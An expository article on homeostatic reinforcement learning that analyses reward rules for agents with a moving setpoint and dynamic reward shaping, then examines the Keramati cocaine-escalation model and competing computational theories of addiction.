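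Any agent that discounts future reward gains from pressing if the later setpoint shift only cancels the relief. If the setpoint rises by 1 instead of 2, the press is worth 1 − γ¹⁰, which is positive for any γ below 1. This is reasonable, since the agent has ten steps with less drive and ends up no worse off than it started.

Ending a training episode soon after the press has the same effect as extreme discounting. If the episode stops before the tenth step after the press, the penalty never arrives and the press has a value of 1 at every discount factor. The penalty therefore works only if it arrives before the episode ends, and short episodes can train an agent to ignore a slow-moving setpoint altogether.

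### Rewarding the level of drive

A designer could avoid differences and penalise the agent at each step for the drive it has:

r = −D(hₜ₊₁; hₜ₊₁*)

Here the agent gets no separate bonus for relief. The best it can do is bring the penalty to zero and keep it there, so it never gains by recreating drive just to relieve it again. The table compares the three rules without discounting, using the plain distance and a starting gap of 1.

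| Ten steps of | Uncharged | Charged | Level of drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressing | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Pressing, setpoint rises 1 each time | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Pressing, setpoint rises 2 each time | 10 | −10 | −65 |

Under the uncharged rule, pressing beats not pressing in both cases. Under the other two rules it never does.

With discounting, the charged rule and the level rule are closer than they look. Comparing the formulas shows that

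charged return = D₀ + (1 − γ) × level return

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the two rules rank all policies in the same order. This is Keramati and Gutkin's theorem carried over to a moving setpoint. It follows that rewarding the level does nothing for the impatient agent. The press with the delayed shift spares it 1 unit of penalty for ten steps and costs it 1 unit at every step after that, which comes to

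(1 − 2γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

The numerator is the value of the press under the charged rule, so the break-even is again 0.933. At γ = 0.9, the press is worth 3.03 under the level rule, so the agent presses.

At γ = 1, the level rule still penalises time spent in need, but the charged rule no longer does. In a run of more than 20 steps, an undiscounted agent under the level rule will refuse the press with the delayed shift, because the extra penalty after the shift outweighs the ten steps of relief.

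The level rule must also use the current setpoint. If it measures the drive after the press but before the setpoint has moved, the agent in the ten-press example always appears to be on target. Ten presses then score 0 and ten idle steps score −10, so pressing scores 10 more than idling, as it does under the uncharged rule. The error matters less if the setpoint rises by 2 each time, because later measurements include the widening gap. Ten presses then score −45, and idling is better. A penalty on the level is more robust than an uncharged difference, but it can still favor pressing when the setpoint is out of date.

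A drawback of counting shifts is that the agent gains reward when the setpoint moves closer, just as it loses reward when the setpoint moves away. Suppose a robot has 50 watt-hours and something lowers its setpoint from 80 to 50. The robot receives a reward of 30 under the charged rule and nothing under the uncharged rule. Under the level rule, its penalty disappears. The charged rule therefore gives an optimiser a reason to cause such a shift, which the uncharged rule does not, though whether it would do so on purpose is a separate question.

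### Shaping with a changing potential

The closest published result concerns reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem assumed that each state's potential Φ stays fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) dropped that assumption. Several programs already updated their potentials during learning, and researchers had argued that the potential must converge before the agent can. But in one case the agent reached an optimal policy even though nothing guaranteed that the potential would converge.

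Devlin and Kudenko add to the reward, for a move from state s at time t to state s′ at time t′, the amount

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The agent adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same number on leaving, even if the designer has changed the potential of every state in the meantime. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀, t₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. No action can affect that number, so adding these terms does not change the best policy.

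They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time a shaped agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential, so the shaping reward kept changing. In one version the potentials ranged from 0 to 50, and in another the range grew with distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to walk away from it. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. In a second test, two agents had to coordinate for a reward of 10 and risked losing 10 if they failed. The random potentials went up to 50, much larger than the real rewards, but the pairs never settled on the losing outcome.

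As Devlin and Kudenko note, slow learning is unsurprising in these tests because the potentials carried no useful information. The tests do show how much noise the cancellation can tolerate. However, the result covers only the best policy, and a changing potential can still alter what the agent does while learning it. With a fixed potential, shaping has the same effect on learning as a suitable choice of initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this equivalence fails once the potential changes, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes.

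To apply the theorem to a moving setpoint, we set the potential to minus the drive, measured against the current setpoint. As with a fixed setpoint, the charged reward then splits into a shaping term and a penalty, which is a scaled-down version of the level rule. The published theorem and the algebra above therefore give the same result for the charged rule.

The theorem does not cover the uncharged rule, which takes both potentials from the start of the step. The rule counts a state at one potential when the agent arrives and at another when it leaves, and the difference stays in the total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that the guarantee requires using the potential in force at departure and the potential in force at arrival. Summaries of the theorem can omit this condition. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping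 with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which relies on the theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training, describes the guarantee simply as still holding when the potential changes over time. A reader who relied on that sentence alone could wrongly conclude that the uncharged rule is safe.

A potential that depends on the agent's action can also break the guarantee. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues devised a way in 2015 to turn any reward into a changing, action-dependent potential, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the best policy. The starting potential remains after the other terms cancel, and if it depends on the first action, it affects the comparison between actions.

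Under the charged rule, the same objection does not apply to a setpoint moved by the agent's own presses, because the starting drive uses the setpoint from before the press, which the press cannot change. One can also treat the setpoint as part of the agent's state, which makes the drive a fixed function of two changing numbers, h and h*. Bahrpeyma distinguishes in general between a shaping rule that someone revises and a fixed rule applied to a changing input. With the setpoint in the state, the charged rule needs only the original 1999 theorem. To choose well between actions whose value depends on its setpoint, the agent must observe the setpoint or enough of its history to work it out.

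Bahrpeyma also requires the potentials in an endless task to stay bounded, and a setpoint that rises forever can violate this. The violation is harmless in the ten-press loop and its variants, because the gap grows by a fixed amount per step and discounting eventually outweighs that growth. If the gap instead grew by a factor of 1/γ or more at each step, discounting would leave a term that never fades.

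A larger limitation of Devlin and Kudenko's theorem is that it assumes a reward other than shaping defines the agent's task. It guarantees only that shaping will not distract the agent from that task. A homeostatic agent may have no reward except the penalty on drive, which changes with the setpoint. If so, once the setpoint has reached 110 watt-hours, the agent's task is to bring the robot's battery to 110, and the theorem does not guarantee that the battery will stay at 80.

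Finally, a program can accidentally turn the charged rule into an uncharged one. Many learning programs store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the program may recompute that step's reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of doing this. Updating the potential at only one end of the step breaks the cancellation. Updating it at both ends gives a valid fixed-potential reward for the moment, but the agent then trains on a series of different problems.

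When the setpoint moves, that second method leaves out the shifts. Suppose the agent in the ten-press example has reached a setpoint of 10 and rescores its first press, which took the internal state from 0 to 1. Measured against the current setpoint, the drive falls from 10 to 9, so the press now scores 1, although the charged rule scored it 0 when the agent made it. Every other stored press below the current setpoint also scores 1, so the agent learns that pressing is worth 1. Storing the original pair of setpoints with each step would preserve the charge.

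## How cocaine could raise the setpoint: a computational model

In a common laboratory test of addiction, a rat presses a lever to receive cocaine through a tube in a vein. Rats that have the lever for several hours a day take more and more of the drug over successive sessions, which researchers call escalation. Keramati and colleagues attribute escalation to a shift in a setpoint. In their model, cocaine brings an internal quantity closer to its setpoint within seconds, while repeated use raises the setpoint over days.

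*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) sorts earlier computational work on addiction into economic models, where drugs are overvalued goods, homeostatic models, where drugs shift a setpoint, and reinforcement-learning models, where drugs corrupt learning. Homeostatic models could explain why rats space their doses evenly, but not how a rat learns to press the lever or why it stops when the lever no longer delivers the drug. The 2017 model therefore combines a shifting setpoint with an agent that learns.

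Serge Ahmed, who helped develop the 2017 model, published an earlier homeostatic model with George Koob in 2005. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (Levy et al., 2013) reports that the 2005 model used constants for the drug's lasting effects. Levy and colleagues made those effects change with drug use in a simulation of smokers. Their version had 21 time-dependent processes, and they acknowledged that it might have too many parameters for the evidence to determine. The 2017 model is much simpler than theirs.

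### The model step by step

One press of the simulated lever starts an infusion that lasts 4 seconds. The lever then stops working for 20 seconds, so the agent can take at most 150 infusions an hour.

The infusion quickly raises the internal state, h, which falls again as the body eliminates the drug. If the next infusion comes before the last has worn off, their effects add up. Keramati and colleagues suggest that h corresponds to the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the striatum, a brain region involved in motivation. They think the brain probably regulates how this dopamine affects neurons there rather than the dopamine level itself. In the simulations, h is just a number, which is 0 when the agent has no cocaine in its system.

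Before each choice, the agent predicts the dose each available action would bring and calculates how much closer that dose would move h to the setpoint, h*. The expected fall in drive is the reward, which the agent weighs against a small penalty for pressing.

Each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, by an amount that depends on the dose, and the setpoint falls again during time without cocaine. It has a floor of 100, where an agent that has never had cocaine normally starts, and a cap of 200, because a biological quantity cannot grow without limit.

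The article describes these rules in words and leaves its parameter values to a supplementary table. In symbols, a minimal version would be

next h = (1 − e) × h + dose

next h* = h* + a × dose − b, kept between 100 and 200

where e is the share of the drug that the body eliminates in each step, a is how far one unit of cocaine lifts the setpoint, and b is how far the setpoint recovers in each step. These equations are only an illustration, and they leave out the few seconds that an infusion takes to reach its full effect.

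Keramati and colleagues used a single set of parameter values for every simulation, so they could not tune the model separately to each result. However, most of the rat data came from Ahmed and his co-workers, so the model's success depends heavily on the methods of one laboratory.

### Why a higher setpoint takes more cocaine

The simulated rat begins each session at h = 0, far below its setpoint, and presses as fast as the lever allows. Researchers call this burst loading. In one simulation, the rat reached the setpoint after five infusions. After that, the rat presses at a steady rate, just often enough to replace the cocaine its body eliminates.

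This agent reaches its setpoint within minutes, unlike the miswired heater. It keeps pressing because its internal state decays, as a hungry animal's does. It presses more as the weeks go by because the setpoint rises.

Holding the drug at a higher level takes more doses because the body eliminates a fixed share of it per unit of time. Suppose that share is 10% and each dose adds 5 to the level. An agent that holds its level at 100 loses 10 per unit of time and needs two doses to replace that. At 200, it loses 20 and needs four doses.

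| Level the agent maintains | Loss per unit of time | Doses needed if each adds 5 | Doses needed if each adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The same arithmetic explains how rats respond to stronger doses. In Ahmed and Koob's experiments, rats took fewer infusions when each contained more cocaine, and their total hourly intake hardly changed. Escalated rats took more than the others at every dose. In the table, doubling the dose halves the number of infusions but leaves total intake at 10 or 20.

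These patterns alone do not show that the setpoint has moved. If a rat's body began to eliminate 20% of the drug instead of 10%, the rat would need four doses instead of two to hold its level at 100, even with the same setpoint. Measuring the level the rat maintains can distinguish the two explanations, because a higher setpoint would raise that level and faster elimination would not. Keramati and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ahmed and others in which rats maintained considerably higher dopamine during cocaine sessions after their intake escalated than before. This is better evidence for a higher setpoint than the intake figures are.

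### One hour a day against six

Ahmed and Koob reported the basic finding in 1998 and 1999. They gave one group of rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and another group access for six. Intake stayed low and stable in the one-hour group but rose gradually over days in the six-hour group. Keramati and colleagues put the six-hour group's final intake at 200% above the one-hour group's. Taken literally, that is three times as much, but by the arithmetic above, a setpoint that can only double should only double intake. The figures agree if they meant 200% *of* the one-hour level.

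In the model, the groups differ because they spend different amounts of time without the drug. One hour of cocaine raises the setpoint so little that it returns to the floor during the other 23 hours. After a six-hour session, the setpoint doesn't fully recover in the remaining 18 hours, so the next session starts from a higher setpoint.

This implies a critical duration of access, below which there is no escalation. Wee, Specio and Koob found such a threshold in rats in 2007. In the simulations, the threshold is three hours, where the daily rise in the setpoint and the daily recovery cancel out.

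Suppose the setpoint rises by 0.7 units for each hour with cocaine and falls by 0.1 units for each hour without it.

| Daily access | Rise during the session | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Net daily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7 | 2.3 | None, because it returns to the floor |
| 3 hours | 2.1 | 2.1 | None |
| 6 hours | 4.2 | 1.8 | +2.4 |
| 12 hours | 8.4 | 1.2 | +7.2 |

The rates in this example are made up to give a threshold of three hours, but the pattern matches the simulations, in which 12-hour access produced faster escalation than 6-hour access. The example also leaves out a feedback loop in which a higher setpoint leads the agent to take more infusions per hour, and each infusion raises the setpoint further until it reaches the cap.

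The model also predicts that a rat that has already escalated will keep taking cocaine at its escalated rate when limited to three hours of access a day. In the simulations, this schedule neither raised nor lowered an escalated setpoint. An animal on the same schedule with no history of long access did not escalate. Keramati and colleagues list this among the predictions that remained to be tested.

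Intake can fall again if access is short enough. When Ahmed and Koob took rats whose intake had escalated and cut their access from six hours a day to one, the rats' intake declined gradually. It fell faster when access was cut to one hour a week. The simulated setpoint fell in the same way, although five weeks of limited access did not return it fully to its minimum.

Some laboratories do not find escalation with long access, though Keramati and colleagues consider these a small minority. Rats also vary widely in how much they escalate. In *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning*, researchers gave rats seven days of long access and split them into two groups by how much their intake had grown. Intake rose 2.1-fold in the high escalators and only 1.2-fold in the low, yet the two groups took similar total amounts over the seven days, 176 and 165 milligrams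 per kilogram.

If only the amount of cocaine moved the setpoint, the two groups should have escalated about equally. The model can still explain the result if the low escalators started with higher setpoints, which would have had less room to rise before reaching the cap. They probably did take more at the start, since their total intake was similar but grew less. But the setpoint might also move more easily in some rats than in others, and the intake figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

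### What the simulated agent foresees

Keramati and colleagues argue that their agent plans and does not just follow habits. A habit persists for a while after circumstances change, so a purely habitual rat would keep pressing the lever after passing its setpoint, then stop, and be slow to start again even after dropping well below the setpoint. Its intake would alternate between bursts and pauses, but real rats press at regular intervals, even after their intake has escalated.

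But the agent plans for only part of what cocaine does to it. Keramati and colleagues describe the rise in the setpoint as a process that runs in parallel with the agent's forecasts of each dose, and they never say that the agent foresees it. On this description, the agent doesn't lower its estimate of a dose's value to account for the rise in the setpoint.

Foresight would change little for an agent that discounts heavily. One infusion and the pause after it take 24 seconds, so even with a discount factor of 0.99 for each 24-second step, a penalty an hour away counts for 22% of its full value, and one a day away counts for almost nothing.

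Foresight would matter a great deal for a more patient agent, as a rough calculation that is not in the paper shows. The calculation uses the plain distance from the setpoint as the drive and ignores the minutes that the drug takes to build up and wear off. An agent that never takes cocaine spends 24 hours a day 100 units below its setpoint, a daily total of 2,400. With six hours of access, it spends those hours at its setpoint and the other 18 hours 100 units below it, which lowers the total to 1,800 and leaves the agent better off by its own measure.

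As the setpoint rises, the 18 hours without cocaine get worse. Once the setpoint passes 133, the daily total exceeds 2,400, and the agent would have been better off never starting. At the cap of 200, the total is 3,600.

Stopping at that point makes things worse at first. An agent that gives up cocaine with its setpoint at 200 is in need for all 24 hours, for a total of 4,800 on the first day. If the setpoint recovers by 0.1 units an hour, as in the earlier example, the daily total falls back to 3,600 after about three weeks, and the setpoint reaches the floor after about six. An agent that looks only a few days ahead would do better, by its own measure, to keep taking cocaine, even if its predictions were perfect.

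### Two predictions tested in rats

The model first predicts that rats with higher setpoints will have lower critical doses and higher maximum infusion rates. A rat's critical dose is the smallest amount of cocaine per infusion for which it will press at all, and its maximum infusion rate is the fastest it presses at any dose.

The maximum rate is higher because a higher level takes more infusions to maintain. The critical dose is lower because, if drive steepens with distance as in the 2014 theory, a rat further from its setpoint gets more reward from the same dose. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, the first dose of 5 gives a reward of 975 when the setpoint is 100 and 1,975 when it is 200. If the effort of a press offsets 975 units of reward, the rat with the lower setpoint will not press for a dose below 5, but the other will press for about 2.5.

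Keramati and colleagues checked this against data that Ahmed's group published in 2007 on 17 rats taking different doses of cocaine. Rats with lower critical doses did have higher maximum rates, and the correlation was significant (p < 0.01).

But the correlation does not show that the rats had different setpoints. Imagine two rats that both maintain a level of 100 and lose 10 per unit of time, but the second is less averse to pressing. The first works only for doses of 5 or more, so its maximum rate is about 2 infusions per unit of time. The second also works for doses of 2.5, and at that dose it needs 4 infusions per unit of time to maintain the same level. The second rat therefore has a lower critical dose and a higher maximum rate, even though the setpoints are equal.

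The second, more distinctive prediction of the 2017 model is that the agent lets its internal state drop below the setpoint before pressing, so that each dose raises the state back above it. The agent does this to minimise its average distance from the setpoint. Earlier homeostatic models assumed that a rat presses whenever its state drops to the setpoint, so the state always stays above it.

The two accounts predict different responses to a sudden drop in dose. If the setpoint is 100 and each infusion adds 16, the agent presses when its level falls to about 92, and the infusion raises it to 108. If the dose then falls to an eighth without warning, the next infusion raises the level only from 92 to 94. The agent needs three more in quick succession to reach 100, and can then settle into a slower rhythm. In the earlier models, the rat presses at 100 and rises to 102 instead of 116. It must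 press more often from then on, but it has no shortfall to make up, so there is no initial burst.

For the test, 21 rats worked in two-hour sessions. Each infusion contained 1 milligram of cocaine in the first hour and 0.125 milligrams in the second, with no signal to mark the change. As the model predicted, the rats responded in a brief burst after the dose was cut. The first two intervals between infusions were significantly shorter than the intervals between the 10th and 20th responses, by which time Keramati and colleagues assumed the rats had settled down.

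This result counts against the older models, but a burst could have another cause. Animals often respond faster briefly when an expected reward shrinks or disappears, whether or not they are regulating an internal state. A stronger test would measure dopamine just before each press. The model predicts that rats taking small doses will press at a higher dopamine level than rats taking large ones, while the older models predict the same level for both.

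Neither experiment tested whether cocaine moves the setpoint. The first compared different rats, and the second lasted only two hours, during which the model's setpoint hardly changes. The evidence for a moving setpoint comes from escalation and from the higher dopamine level that escalated rats maintain.

### Punishment and relapse

People with an addiction often keep taking a drug despite the harm it does them. Ahmed studied a version of this in rats in 2012 by pairing cocaine with an electric shock. Both the one-hour and six-hour groups quickly cut their intake. When the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their earlier rate within the first 45-minute session, while the one-hour rats' intake was still low three sessions later.

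In the simulation, each shock carries a fixed penalty. After the shocks end, agents with raised and normal setpoints both still expect them, and an agent can find out that they have stopped only by pressing. An agent with a raised setpoint has just enough need to press occasionally, so it finds out, while some agents with a normal setpoint never press again. The model explains persistence under threat of punishment without assuming that the animal has lost control of its actions.

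Relapse involves learning as well as need. In a 2011 experiment that the model reproduces, Mihindou and colleagues gave rats 32 six-hour sessions with cocaine, then stopped the lever from delivering it. The rats gave up pressing, but an injection of cocaine from the experimenters made them start again for a while. In the model, the agent learns that the lever no longer works, but only for the internal state it is in without cocaine. The injection puts it in a different state, in which it still expects the lever to work.

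After ten days of such injections with a useless lever, the rats no longer responded to the injections. In the simulation, this happens because the agent learns that the lever is useless in both states. Its setpoint remains well above normal, however, so Keramati and colleagues predicted that if the lever began to deliver cocaine again, intake would return to its escalated level within one six-hour session.

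Girardeau, Navailles and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Relapse to cocaine use persists following extinction of drug-primed craving* and found that the training had no major effect on relapse. The rats returned to their earlier pattern of cocaine use, even though two brain regions involved in renewed drug-seeking no longer responded to cocaine injections. The researchers had hoped to prevent relapse, and the related doctoral thesis, *Validation d’une stratégie de prévention de la rechute*, calls the outcome "contrary to our initial hope". The result agrees with the model, but both come from the same research group, which includes Ahmed. The rats might also have returned to their old habits simply because they relearned that the lever worked.

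It is also unclear how long before the data the prediction was made. An early version of the article, *An integrated homeostatic reinforcement learning theory of motivation* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2015), already reported that new experiments had confirmed predictions about "cocaine-primed craving and relapse". The 2017 version lists rapid re-escalation among the predictions still to be tested.

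Later theoretical work has taken up the general idea. *Misdeed of the need* (Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin, 2017) reviews computational accounts of the transition to addiction, and was written by three of the researchers who developed the model. *The traps of adaptation* (Rigoli and Pezzulo, 2023) treats addiction as a fault in judging things relative to a reference point. The broader theory still uses a fixed setpoint, as in the equations that Yoshida and colleagues, including Gutkin, set out in 2025.

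### The deficit before the first dose

The model's main weakness is that cocaine rewards only an animal that already needs it. If a rat that had never taken the drug were at its setpoint, the first dose would push it above the setpoint, and the negative reward would give it no reason to press again. The simulations avoid this by starting every agent with an internal state of 0 and a setpoint of at least 100. Since the setpoint never falls below its floor, an agent that has fully recovered from escalation still needs cocaine as much as it did at the start.

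Yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough. Animals readily give themselves drugs without experimenters first having to create a need. Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, mentions this among the findings that turned researchers away from drive-reduction theories.

Keramati and colleagues accept the implication and argue that most laboratory rats are in deficit. They suggest that living in a bare cage, with little company, novelty or activity, leaves the brain's reward system below its normal level. They regard such rats as a model of people vulnerable to addiction, not of people in general. On this view, rats in richer surroundings should take less cocaine.

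Their best-known evidence is Rat Park, an experiment that Alexander and colleagues published in 1981. Rats that lived together in a large colony with plenty to do drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone in standard cages. Later studies found similar effects with other drugs when researchers gave rats novel objects, companions or alternative rewards.

The Rat Park rats drank morphine, so the result does not bear directly on cocaine infusions. A simpler explanation is also that the colony rats may have found the drug just as rewarding as the caged rats did but preferred the other activities available to them. An experiment could test this by raising some rats in company and others alone, then offering them all cocaine in the same bare chamber. Keramati and colleagues cite a similar study by Howes and others (2000), whose title reports a "leftward shift" in how rats reared in isolation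 took up cocaine, meaning that they began at lower doses. A deficit would explain this, though isolation could also change a rat's response to cocaine in other ways.

Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that there was no objective measure of the deficit apart from drug-taking itself. This makes the argument partly circular, because the deficit is meant to explain the rat's cocaine-taking, which is also the evidence for the deficit. Measuring the deficit directly would resolve this problem.

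One proposal is that a high setpoint corresponds to a shortage of D2 receptors, one of the types of receptor through which dopamine acts on neurons. In the simulations, the setpoint is 1,000 divided by the D2 level, so halving the level from 10 to 5 doubles the setpoint from 100 to 200. The proposal fits evidence from primates. Monkeys with fewer available D2 receptors take cocaine at a higher rate, and people with fewer of them report more pleasure from stimulant drugs. However, the model of escalation is based on rats, and researchers have not consistently found fewer D2 receptors in the relevant part of the rat striatum after escalation.

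## Other explanations of repeated drug seeking

The 2017 setpoint model works only if a rat already has a deficit when it first receives cocaine. Other theories of addiction don't require that deficit, and several don't include a setpoint. These theories can also explain drug-taking that persists or grows, so escalation alone is weak evidence that a setpoint has moved.

### A counter-reaction that grows with use

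New opiate users typically feel a rush of pleasure, then some hours of discomfort and craving, and then normal again. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that most strong feelings follow this course because the brain opposes them. The direct response to the drug, which they called the *a* process, rises fast and stops when the drug does. It triggers an opposing *b* process, which starts late and builds and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the difference, *a* − *b*.

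Repetition barely changes the *a* process, but it makes the *b* process start sooner, grow larger and last longer. Disuse weakens the *b* process again. Suppose the *a* process always has a strength of 10. If the *b* process reaches 3 at first, the user feels +7 while the drug acts and −3 afterwards. If it later reaches 9, the user feels +1 and then −9. The drug now brings hardly any pleasure, but taking it is the quickest way to end the discomfort.

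The best measurements that Solomon and Corbit cite come from dogs that received ten-second electric shocks. At first a dog's heart sped up during the shock, by 150 beats a minute in some cases, then slowed to 20 or 30 beats below normal and recovered within a minute. After several sessions the shock hardly raised the heart rate. When the shock ended, the rate sometimes fell more than 50 beats below normal and took two to five minutes to recover.

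In opponent-process theory, a drug's initial effect is offset by a counter-reaction that grows with use. This closely resembles measuring an internal state against a rising setpoint, and both theories predict tolerance and worsening withdrawal. However, opponent-process theory allows a first dose to please someone who needs nothing, whereas under drive reduction it is rewarding only to someone below the setpoint. Opponent-process theory also covers experiences that people wouldn't describe as meeting a need, such as parachuting. Novice parachutists are terrified in the air and stunned on landing, while experienced ones feel little fear and can stay elated for hours.

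The theory also implies that a pleasure with a brief after-effect should not become an addiction. A laboratory dog that has eaten one sweet stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest. The craving ends without a second sweet, so the dog never learns to use sweets to end it. But the theory is hard to test more precisely. *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* (Metin and Sengor, 2012) points out that Solomon and Corbit gave no mathematical model and did not explain the different time scales of the two processes.

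### A lasting fall in reward function

George Koob and Michel Le Moal looked for the b process in the brain. In their allostatic account, repeated drug use makes the reward system less responsive and activates the brain's stress systems. If the next dose arrives before these changes have faded, they accumulate, and the user's ordinary mood settles at a lower level.

The main evidence comes from rats with electrodes in the brain's reward pathways. The weakest pulse of current a rat will work for is its reward threshold, and a higher threshold means the reward system has become less sensitive. Koob describes an experiment that tracked these thresholds in rats with access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day. In the six-hour rats, thresholds had not returned to normal by the start of the next session, and they climbed from session to session. Thresholds stayed level in the one-hour rats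 and in controls. The rise came before the escalation in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it.

That order of events rules out the possibility that the rats' thresholds rose only because they were already taking more cocaine. It does not prove that the higher thresholds made them take more, since longer access could have raised both thresholds and intake at different speeds. Experiments with methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine gave similar results, but one nicotine study, *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, did not. Its rats had access to nicotine for 23 hours at a time, three times a week. Withdrawal raised their thresholds in the fifth and seventh weeks, but their intake fell over the 21 sessions. A less sensitive reward system is therefore not enough to produce escalation, at least with nicotine on that schedule.

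Drugs that block corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a stress signal in the brain, provide a more direct test. According to Koob, they reduce the extra intake of cocaine, heroin and nicotine that long access produces. Koob sees this as evidence that rats take more of the drug to relieve distress. Robinson and Berridge disagree in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), because food also releases CRF, and rats seek out stimulation of CRF signals in some of the same brain regions. Blocking CRF might simply make the drug less attractive.

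A fall in reward function is easy to confuse with a rise in the setpoint. Suppose a rat without cocaine has an internal state of 0 and a setpoint of 100. Its drive rises to 150 if either its setpoint rises to 150 or its internal state without the drug falls to −50. The rat will take more cocaine in both cases, but it will hold its internal state at 150 if the setpoint has risen and only bring it back to 100 if the internal state has fallen.

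Escalated rats have a higher dopamine level, which is the best evidence for a moving setpoint and seems to favour the first explanation. But it would also fit the second if the rats' neurons had become less responsive to dopamine, because the rats would then need more of it for the same effect. An experiment to decide between the two would have to measure how those neurons respond to dopamine.

### A prediction error that never goes away

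In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, described a way for drug-taking to grow without any need. The model uses a standard method in reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each state, meaning the future reward it expects from there. After each step it compares this estimate with what happened. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = γᵈ[R + V(next state)] − V(present state)

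Here R is the reward, V is a state's estimated value, and γᵈ is the discount for a delay of d steps. The agent adds a fraction η of the error to its estimate for the current state. Once it predicts the reward correctly, the error is zero and the estimate stops changing.

Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that it produces a positive error however well the animal has predicted its effects. If B is the size of that boost, the error becomes

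δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next state)] − V(present state) + B, B}

The expression takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error never falls below B. The table compares an ordinary reward with a drug, using R = 1 for both and B = 0.1 for the drug. The agent corrects half of each error (η = 0.5), the delay is negligible, and nothing of value follows the reward.

| Occasion | Ordinary reward: error | Ordinary reward: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
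|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 4th | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| 5th | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| 6th | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.13 |

The value of the ordinary reward converges to 1. From the fifth dose on, the value of the drug rises by 0.05 per dose, reaching 5.83 after 100 doses. This growth comes entirely from the lower limit on the error. Without that limit, the drug would behave like a slightly larger ordinary reward and its value would settle at 1.1. Penalizing the agent for setpoint shifts would not stop the growth, because the reward is normal and the fault is in the learning signal.

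In Redish's simulations, agents chose the drug more often as they gained experience with it. They could still choose an alternative reward if it was large enough, which may be why paying people to abstain works for some drug users. Raising the cost of each choice also reduced drug-taking, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of an ordinary reward.

The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced animal, one at the cue that signals the drug and another when the drug arrives. A fully expected ordinary reward should produce only the burst at the cue. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and others that found both bursts in rats trained with cocaine. The review *Disordered gambling* describes the results in humans as more ambiguous. It also says the model seems to treat addiction as specific to drugs, although gambling can become addictive without putting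 any chemical into the brain.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value grows forever, and showed that it stays finite if dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. Metin and Sengor describe a different limit, from Dezfouli and colleagues, in which long drug use raises a baseline that the agent subtracts from each reward. The drug's value stops growing once this makes the error negative. This baseline is close to a moving reference level, which the original theory lacked.

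The two kinds of model still differ on what happens when doses are far apart. In Redish's original model, only the number of doses matters, so one hour of drug access a day should eventually have the same effect as six. In the setpoint model it never does. Rats given one hour a day keep a stable intake, which favours the setpoint model. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Redish set out to explain what an animal chooses, not how much it takes in an hour.

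### Judging the drug against a reference point

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with what they are used to. Rigoli and Pezzulo apply this idea to addiction by giving each setting in a person's life, such as home or work, its own reference point, μ. The subjective value of an experience of size R is

V(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R − μ)/σ))

where σ measures how much experiences in that setting usually vary. The value lies between 0 and 1, and an experience equal to the reference point scores 0.5, which is neutral. Repeated drug use raises the average experience in that setting and so raises μ. Rigoli and Pezzulo define craving as the value of taking the drug minus the value of abstaining.

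In their example, σ is 20, the drug has a size of 90 and abstaining has a size of 40. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last column extends the calculation to a still higher reference point.

| | μ = 40 | μ = 65 | μ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Abstaining | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Craving | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

As the reference point rises from 40 to 65, the drug becomes less enjoyable, abstaining becomes unpleasant and craving grows. Craving falls beyond 65 because 65 is halfway between the values for taking the drug and abstaining. The formula predicts that craving at a fixed dose eventually declines in the heaviest users, unless they take larger doses.

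One of Rigoli and Pezzulo's three criticisms of setpoint models is that they treat value as a linear function of distance from the setpoint, so the gap in value between taking the drug and abstaining never widens. This criticism does not apply to models in which drive rises more steeply with distance, such as Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 theory, because a higher setpoint then makes each dose worth more.

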